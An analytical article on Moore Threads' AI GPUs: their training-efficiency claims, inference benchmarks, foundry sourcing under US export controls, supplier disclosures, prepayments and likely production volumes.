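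No cluster reaches its theoretical peak, because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other. Developers measure the loss with model FLOPS utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed of each)

"Active" parameters are those the model uses for a given token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so only a fraction of its parameters are active.

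Moore Threads has published several efficiency figures that are easy to confuse. In its prospectus, the company claims "nearly 80%" end-to-end computing efficiency in training language models, without defining the term. It also claims there that KUAE's software raises MFU to 60%, from an industry average of 35%. Xu reports in *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* that Zhang Jianzhong, at the company's developer conference in December 2025, gave figures of 60% for dense models and 40% for mixture-of-experts models on a cluster of ten thousand GPUs. Huanqiu identifies these two figures as MFU. The product page gives them for specific models, with more than 60% for the dense Llama3-70B and more than 40% for the mixture-of-experts DeepSeek-236B.

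The 80% figure is unlikely to be MFU. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 TFLOPS as the most an H100 achieves in plain matrix multiplication, which is 80% of its peak. A training run also has to communicate, load data and do other kinds of arithmetic, so its MFU should be well below that. The company does not explain its calculation, but it may be comparing the speed of a large cluster with what its servers achieve separately.

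An MFU of 60% is high but possible. The *Deep Ignorance* runs averaged 56% on H100s. Other teams did much worse. *EngGPT2* reports an average of about 21% and a best of 31% on A100s, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% on B300s. The lower figure for mixture-of-experts models is also expected, because sending tokens to different experts adds communication and breaks the arithmetic into smaller pieces.

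The 60% MFU may be overstated. Moore Threads partly credits FP8 for the improvement, but using FP8 doubles the theoretical peak, so a run would have to become twice as fast just to keep the same MFU. If FP8 raised the percentage, the company was probably still dividing by the FP16 peak, and 60% of the FP16 peak is only 30% of the FP8 peak.

A high percentage also doesn't necessarily mean high absolute speed. At 60% of 500 TFLOPS, an S5000 would achieve 300 TFLOPS, while the H100s in *Deep Ignorance* averaged 558. The S5000 has an advantage in percentage terms because its links are almost as fast as the H100's but serve only half as much arithmetic, so its cores should spend less time waiting.

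Zhang Jianzhong also said that the large cluster's linear scaling efficiency was close to 95%, meaning that adding GPUs increased speed almost in proportion. He put effective training time above 90%, with the rest presumably lost to faults and restarts. In a 30-day run, that could mean almost three days without progress. If the MFU figure leaves out these interruptions, the cluster's average MFU for dense models could be as low as 54% over a whole run.

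### Models trained on Moore Threads GPUs

*RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), a paper on an 8-billion-parameter AI model for robots, provides the best outside evidence. It compares a version trained on Nvidia GPUs with one trained on Moore Threads GPUs, and describes a training run on a cluster of a thousand non-Nvidia devices. The final training loss, a measure of the model's error, was within 0.62% of the result on Nvidia hardware. Both versions averaged 75.82 across five tests of spatial reasoning, with the Moore Threads version slightly better on two and slightly worse on three.

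This is good evidence that the chips calculate correctly and that the software can keep a large job running, but not that the cluster is fast, since a slow cluster can produce an equally good model if it runs for longer. The same applies to the company's own comparison, in which DeepSeek-236B's loss on ten thousand GPUs stayed within 0.6% of its loss on a rival cluster for the first 30,000 steps. It also applies to a claim in Zhang's report for TMTPost that models trained on KUAE beat those trained on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, in tests after training.

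Moore Threads describes its set-up more fully for Wan2.1, a video-generation model. Sixteen S5000s in two servers processed 61.83 samples a second at an MFU of 51%, but the company doesn't give an Nvidia system's speed on the same job. For training more generally, it claims "over 74%" of flagship performance. If the flagship is the H100 and the S5000 runs at 60% MFU, the H100 would have to run at about 41% MFU, well below the 56% in *Deep Ignorance*.

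Cheng and colleagues also used Moore Threads clusters to train MusaCoder, two kernel-writing models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained existing language models on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes code and the system runs it and rewards successful attempts. This tests a cluster in a different way, because the GPUs have to generate text and run unpredictable new code as well as train.

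### Running DeepSeek R1 and GLM-5.2

Running a trained language model has two stages. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each token, it has to read the model's active parameters and its record of the conversation from memory, so decode depends more on memory bandwidth.

In December 2025 Moore Threads and SiliconFlow, a company that runs AI models for customers, published results for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Xu reports more than 4,000 tokens a second per card in prefill and more than 1,000 in decode. The product page lists the same figures for a system of 48 S5000s, with two servers for prefill and four for decode. One eight-card server cannot hold R1's parameters, which take up about 671 GB in FP8, because its cards have only 640 GB of memory in total.

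The test conditions were reasonable for a chat service. In the prefill test, prompts were 4,000 tokens long and the first token took at most four seconds on average. In the decode test, each later token took at most a tenth of a second on average, so a user would see at least ten tokens a second. At that minimum speed, a card generating 1,000 tokens a second would serve about 100 users at once.

R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter. Reading 4,000 tokens a second therefore needs about 300 TFLOPS, or 30% of the estimated FP8 peak, which makes the prefill result plausible. But the companies published no Nvidia result under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show whether the S5000 is faster or slower than its rivals.

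The August 2026 white paper describes a test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also on 48 cards. For prompts of 64,000 tokens, Moore Threads reports a prefill speed of 95,920 tokens a second per eight-card server, with a median wait of 5.7 seconds. For prompts of 400,000 tokens, the speed falls to 44,206. But the servers had already processed and stored 90% of each prompt, so at 64,000 tokens each server processed only about 9,600 new tokens a second, or 1,200 per card.

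The test used S5000s for both stages, but Moore Threads recommends that customers use them for prefill and an unnamed GPU with high memory bandwidth, "GPU A*", for decode. The company presents this as a way to save money, but the split also suggests that the S5000's memory bandwidth, which is undisclosed, is weak relative to its arithmetic performance.

### Sales and successors

Pinghu and KUAE2 both date from 2024. Moore Threads reported large-scale sales of the S5000 in its results for the first half of 2026, with installations in Beijing, Wuxi, Hangzhou and other cities, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Revenue from all products in those six months was 1.736 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025. AI products alone had earned about 1 billion yuan from 2022 to June 2025. The company attributed the revenue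 growth in the first half of 2026 to demand for AI and sales of KUAE clusters.

Revenue grew to almost two and a half times its previous level while gross profit roughly doubled, so the gross margin fell from about 69% to 57%. The net loss still shrank by 96%.

At the December 2025 conference, Moore Threads announced Pinghu's successor, an architecture called Huagang (花港). It supports formats from FP4 to FP64, and the company claims 50% higher computing density and ten times the energy efficiency. The Huashan (华山) AI chip and the Lushan (庐山) graphics chip will use it. TMTPost's report mistakenly describes all three as architectures.

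Zhang Jianzhong said Huashan exceeds Nvidia's Hopper chips in some specifications, including arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. In the company's own comparison, Huashan trails Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation in peak arithmetic and interconnect bandwidth. Huanqiu reports claims that Lushan has 64 times the AI performance, 16 times the geometry processing and 50 times the ray tracing, a method of simulating light. In its prospectus, published a month earlier, the company had promised a workstation GPU only five to eight times as fast as before. The larger multiples probably describe individual functions rather than the speed of a whole program.

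Zhang reported that the company planned to mass-produce the new chips in 2026. In August 2026, however, Global Times still called the S5000 the company's flagship, and its report on the half-year results did not mention Huashan or Lushan.

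## Process nodes, foundries and other outside suppliers

As a fabless company, Moore Threads depends on other firms at every step between the first design and the finished card. In its prospectus, it identifies most of them only by codes such as "Supplier L".

Engineers first describe the chip in code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors, and engineers find errors with the help of emulators, which are machines that imitate the unfinished chip. The software and emulators usually come from specialist vendors. Designers also license many standard parts of the chip, such as memory controllers, from specialist vendors as ready-made blocks called IP. The foundry, which makes the chip, supplies a process design kit containing layout rules and electrical models for its own transistors, so moving a design to another foundry means redoing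 much of the layout.

At tape-out, the foundry turns the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. It uses them to print the first chips on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. If the chips work, it prints more wafers from the same masks. Another company cuts up the wafers, puts each chip in a package with electrical contacts and tests it. Board makers then mount the chips on cards. Servers also need baseboards to connect the GPUs. In 2024, Moore Threads bought 43 million yuan's worth of baseboards from Zhejiang Hongtai Yongcheng, one of the few suppliers it names.

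### Which foundry made each chip?

A process node is a manufacturing generation, such as 12 nm or 7 nm, and smaller numbers generally mean denser, more efficient chips. Moore Threads discloses only that it has moved from 12 nm to 7 nm and beyond. The rest of this table comes from outside reports and inference:

| Chip | Process node | Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 12 nm to 7 nm and beyond (disclosed) | not disclosed |
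| Sudi | 12 nm (reported) | unknown |
| Chunxiao | 7 nm (reported) | TSMC (reported) |
| Quyuan | unknown, probably 7 nm | unknown, probably TSMC |
| Pinghu | unknown, probably 7 nm | unknown, probably SMIC |

Coverage of the S60's launch in 2022 listed Sudi as a 12 nm chip. The entry for Chunxiao is the most reliable because TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, names TSMC's N7 process in the title of its report on the chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world's largest foundry.

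Quyuan's timing suggests that TSMC made it too. The United States put Moore Threads under export restrictions in October 2023, which cut it off from TSMC. Early the next month, Zhang Jianzhong wrote to his staff that the company had completed three GPU chips, according to Li of the news service JW Insights. The third must be Quyuan, so its tape-out almost certainly came before the restrictions. Pinghu is dated 2024, when the most likely manufacturer was SMIC, China's largest foundry.

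The word "beyond" is hard to reconcile with what SMIC can make. LaPedus reported in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* in 2025 that SMIC could make 5 nm chips only in small numbers and with poor yields, meaning too few of them worked. So if SMIC makes Pinghu in volume, the chip is probably a 7 nm design, and "beyond" may refer to development work.

### How US rules reach a foundry in Taiwan

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department added Moore Threads to its Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends those rules to products made abroad, including chips made in Taiwan, if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Moore Threads' entry carries footnote 4, which applies a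 broad version of the rule.

Virtually every advanced foundry uses American tools, so TSMC needs a US licence to make a chip for Moore Threads. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU-Maker Moore Threads Preps New GPUs Despite Ban* explains that officials review such applications with a presumption of denial. The same applies to Samsung and Intel, which left SMIC as the obvious alternative. SMIC also uses American equipment, so on paper the rule covers chips it makes for Moore Threads too, but the US government has much less power to enforce it inside China.

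The next restrictions affected Moore Threads mostly through its competitors. All About Industries' *TSMC suspends chip deliveries under 7nm to China* reports that TSMC stopped delivering chips of 7 nm and below to Chinese AI customers in November 2024. Moore Threads had already lost access to TSMC a year earlier, but now Chinese rivals that had still used TSMC needed SMIC as well. In January 2025 the US government also told foundries to presume that any chip at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example by having an approved packaging company confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule makes it harder for a company on the US Entity List to order chips through another firm.

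SMIC's capacity is limited partly because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can print very fine lines in a single exposure. To print such lines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with different masks. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the one before, so the factory produces fewer wafers and more of the chips have faults.

### Supplier L and the other large suppliers

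Moore Threads lists its five largest suppliers for each period. This table groups most of them by what they sold, with amounts in millions of yuan. A dash means no top-five supplier fell into that category.

| Purchase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers and tape-out | L, 289 | L, 131 | – | – |
| Packaging and testing | F, 59 | – | – | – |
| Licensed designs | J, 70 | R1 and T1, 136 (with simulation tools) | – | – |
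| Design software | – | – | – | JA, 29 |
| Memory | – | – | N, 46 | N, 22 (with electronic parts) |
| Servers and network equipment | 51World, 35 | S1, 35 | B1, 296 | B1, 37 |
| Technical services | – | – | Y, 55 | Y, 34 |
| Raw materials and equipment | – | – | S1, 377 (with services) | S2, 44 |

Supplier L was probably TSMC, or a firm that bought manufacturing from it. Chunxiao went on sale in November 2022, so Moore Threads must have bought wafers for it that year. Supplier L accounted for a third of all the company's purchases in 2022, and each supplier outside the top five sold it less than 36 million yuan of goods and services. If TSMC made Chunxiao, Supplier L most likely supplied the wafers, because the bill for them would have been large.

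Supplier L's disappearance after 2023 is consistent with the timing of Moore Threads' addition to the Entity List, but the restrictions cannot explain the whole decline. Purchases from L fell by 55% in 2023, and the listing came only ten weeks before the end of that year. Weak sales of Chunxiao cards may have contributed. Purchases may also have fallen because chip companies normally spend heavily when they start production and then sell from stock.

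No top-five supplier after 2023 is listed as selling wafers, even though Moore Threads was selling more AI systems than ever. One possible explanation is that the wafers it needed cost relatively little. Suppose each Pinghu package contains one chip of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a foundry can print in one piece. About 64 would fit on a wafer, and if half worked, a cluster of 10,240 GPUs would need 320 wafers. At an assumed 70,000 yuan each, they would cost about 22 million yuan. The fifth-largest supplier in 2024 made sales of 43 million yuan to Moore Threads, so a foundry could have supplied a full KUAE2 cluster without making the list. Even if lower yields or higher prices tripled the cost, it would be less than a quarter of the 296 million yuan that Moore Threads paid B1 for servers and network equipment.

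The wafers could also have come through S1, the largest supplier of 2024. Moore Threads' "raw materials" category includes wafers, servers and electronic parts, and the company doesn't say which of these S1 sold.

Close relatives of Zhang Jianzhong's wife control suppliers S1 and S2, and close relatives of Ma Fengxiang, the head of chip development, control Y. Together the three firms accounted for a third of Moore Threads' purchases in 2024 and a quarter in the first half of 2025. The company disclosed these ties. Outsiders cannot assume that prices were negotiated at arm's length, though the ties are not evidence of wrongdoing.

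### Paying in advance

Moore Threads' prepayments to suppliers rose from 48 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 1.13 billion in June 2025. The percentages in its supplier list imply total purchases of about 315 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Its prepayments were therefore more than three and a half times its purchases in those six months.

A supplier can demand early payment when its product is scarce, so the increase suggests that Moore Threads was securing parts it could not count on buying later. Foundry capacity is an obvious candidate, but wafers alone are an unlikely explanation. At 70,000 yuan a wafer, 1.13 billion yuan would buy about 16,000 wafers, enough for roughly half a million chips on the assumptions above, which is far more than the company's sales could justify. Some of the money may have gone on memory, packaging or servers, but the total isn't broken down by recipient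 or product.

Some of the advance payments may since have become inventory. 苗 (2026), in *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO*, reports that inventory rose from 1.33 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 3.55 billion in June 2026. The company said it was stocking up to meet demand and secure its supply. Goods sold in those six months cost it about 750 million yuan, so at that pace the inventory would last more than two years. Inventory that large rules out a general shortage but not a shortage of a single part, since finished processors may have to wait for memory, for example, or memory for processors.

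Buying this way takes a lot of cash. Moore Threads (2026) reported an operating cash outflow of 1.49 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026, even though it made a small net profit. The Shanghai listing helped pay for these purchases. According to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025), the exchange's committee took less than three months to clear the listing, which aimed to raise 8 billion yuan. In August 2026 Moore Threads announced plans for a second listing, in Hong Kong. In Caixin's *摩尔线程拟赴港上市 上半年营收同比增长147%* (2026), an industry source said that a chip company's finances affect its ability to secure supplies.

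### Replacing foreign suppliers

In its prospectus, Moore Threads responds to the supply risk by citing test chips, Chinese 2.5D packaging, and a process design kit that it developed with a Chinese foundry. The kit and test chips matter because Moore Threads could not simply send a TSMC layout to another foundry. Test chips show whether the new foundry's transistors and circuits behave as the kit predicts, but not how many large GPUs on each wafer will work or how many wafers the foundry will sell.

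2.5D packaging places a processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer, usually silicon, with very fine wiring. AI chips use it mainly to connect the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Thousands of short wires can carry data between them at once, far more than would fit across an ordinary circuit board.

Quyuan probably doesn't need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because ordinary GDDR6 on a 384-bit bus at 16 gigabits a second per line provides exactly its 768 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Pinghu probably does need HBM, since its 80 GB matches the capacity of Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use five 16 GB HBM stacks. Moore Threads' interest in 2.5D packaging also suggests this.

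If Pinghu uses HBM, Moore Threads needs a source of that memory as well as a Chinese foundry and packaging plant. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate HBM production, and in December 2024 the US government restricted HBM sales to China, including sales of HBM made abroad with American technology. Moore Threads could use stock from before the restrictions or buy from Chinese memory makers. Its payments to Supplier N are for "DRAM", which covers both HBM and ordinary memory, so they don't show whether it is buying HBM.

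Electronic design automation (EDA) software is another weak point. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market and also sell emulators and licensed designs. Moore Threads bought simulation tools and licensed designs in 2023 from two suppliers that fit that description, which it identifies only as R1 and T1. Both had left its top five suppliers by 2024. Another unnamed supplier, JA, sold it 29 million yuan of EDA software in the first half of 2025 and could be a Chinese replacement or a foreign vendor. Engineers can keep using old software for a while, but new process nodes need updated tools.

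### Licensed designs and Imagination Technologies

Reports have linked Moore Threads' early chips to graphics designs from Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses its PowerVR GPUs. A licence would help explain how a company founded in 2020 had a working GPU by November 2021, since designing one from scratch normally takes several years.

The supplier list is consistent with these reports but does not confirm them. Supplier J received 70 million yuan for licensed designs in 2022, the year Moore Threads launched Sudi and Chunxiao. J could be Imagination, but it could equally be a vendor of memory controller or PCIe designs, which nearly every GPU company licenses.

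In its prospectus, Moore Threads states that the core technologies of its "latest products" are all self-developed. This claim doesn't cover earlier products, which may contain outside designs. The company also acknowledges that it licenses designs, and calls this common practice in the industry. It lists its 3D graphics architecture as self-developed, with 80 patents. The patents show that the company invented something in that area, but a designer can also patent improvements to a licensed core.

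A 2025 research project covers Moore Threads' own GPU, video, display, on-chip network, chip-to-chip link, cache, processor and DDR memory-controller designs. Some may be new versions of existing blocks, and others may replace licensed ones. The list doesn't include an HBM controller or a PCIe interface, so the company may still license those.

It is therefore plausible that Sudi used Imagination's technology, and the claim that Pinghu was self-developed could still be true. Confirming either would require a licence agreement, a statement from one of the companies or a detailed examination of the chips.

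### Who makes Pinghu, and how many?

SMIC is the most likely manufacturer of Pinghu. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes it as China's only 7 nm-class foundry, and Moore Threads says it has been working with a foundry in China. But neither company has confirmed that SMIC makes the chip. The "2024" in the prospectus might also refer to Pinghu's release rather than its tape-out, so Moore Threads could have prepared an earlier version for TSMC.

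Pinghu 1S adds to the uncertainty. Moore Threads describes it as the fifth generation, but its stated goal is the same as Pinghu's, to train and run models with a trillion parameters. Pinghu 1S could be the result of a move to a new foundry or just an ordinary upgrade, and the company doesn't explain how the two chips differ.

A chip's sale date doesn't reliably show where it was made. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei relied on a stock of TSMC-made chips for its Ascend AI processors through 2024 and 2025. Moore Threads could similarly have sold Quyuan from stock. This is less likely for Pinghu, because the company would have had to buy the chips before October 2023.

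Moore Threads has not published how many S5000s it has sold. If all of its 1.736 billion yuan in revenue for the first half of 2026 had come from one full KUAE2 cluster, that would be about 170,000 yuan per GPU. This is a believable price for a GPU with its share of the servers and network, so the company probably sold around ten or twenty thousand cards in those six months. Huxiu's *摩尔线程拟赴港上市，半年营收超去年全年但现金流持续恶化* (2026) puts the company's share of China's GPU market below 1% and ranks it outside the top ten for AI accelerator shipments in 2025.

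Twenty thousand cards would need about 625 wafers on the earlier assumptions. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month, so Moore Threads would need less than half a day's output. Its difficulty is securing that capacity. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough for Huawei's Ascend chips, but other designers need it too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. James reports that SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity in mid-2026 and had told customers to expect higher prices, which it called "fairer pricing".
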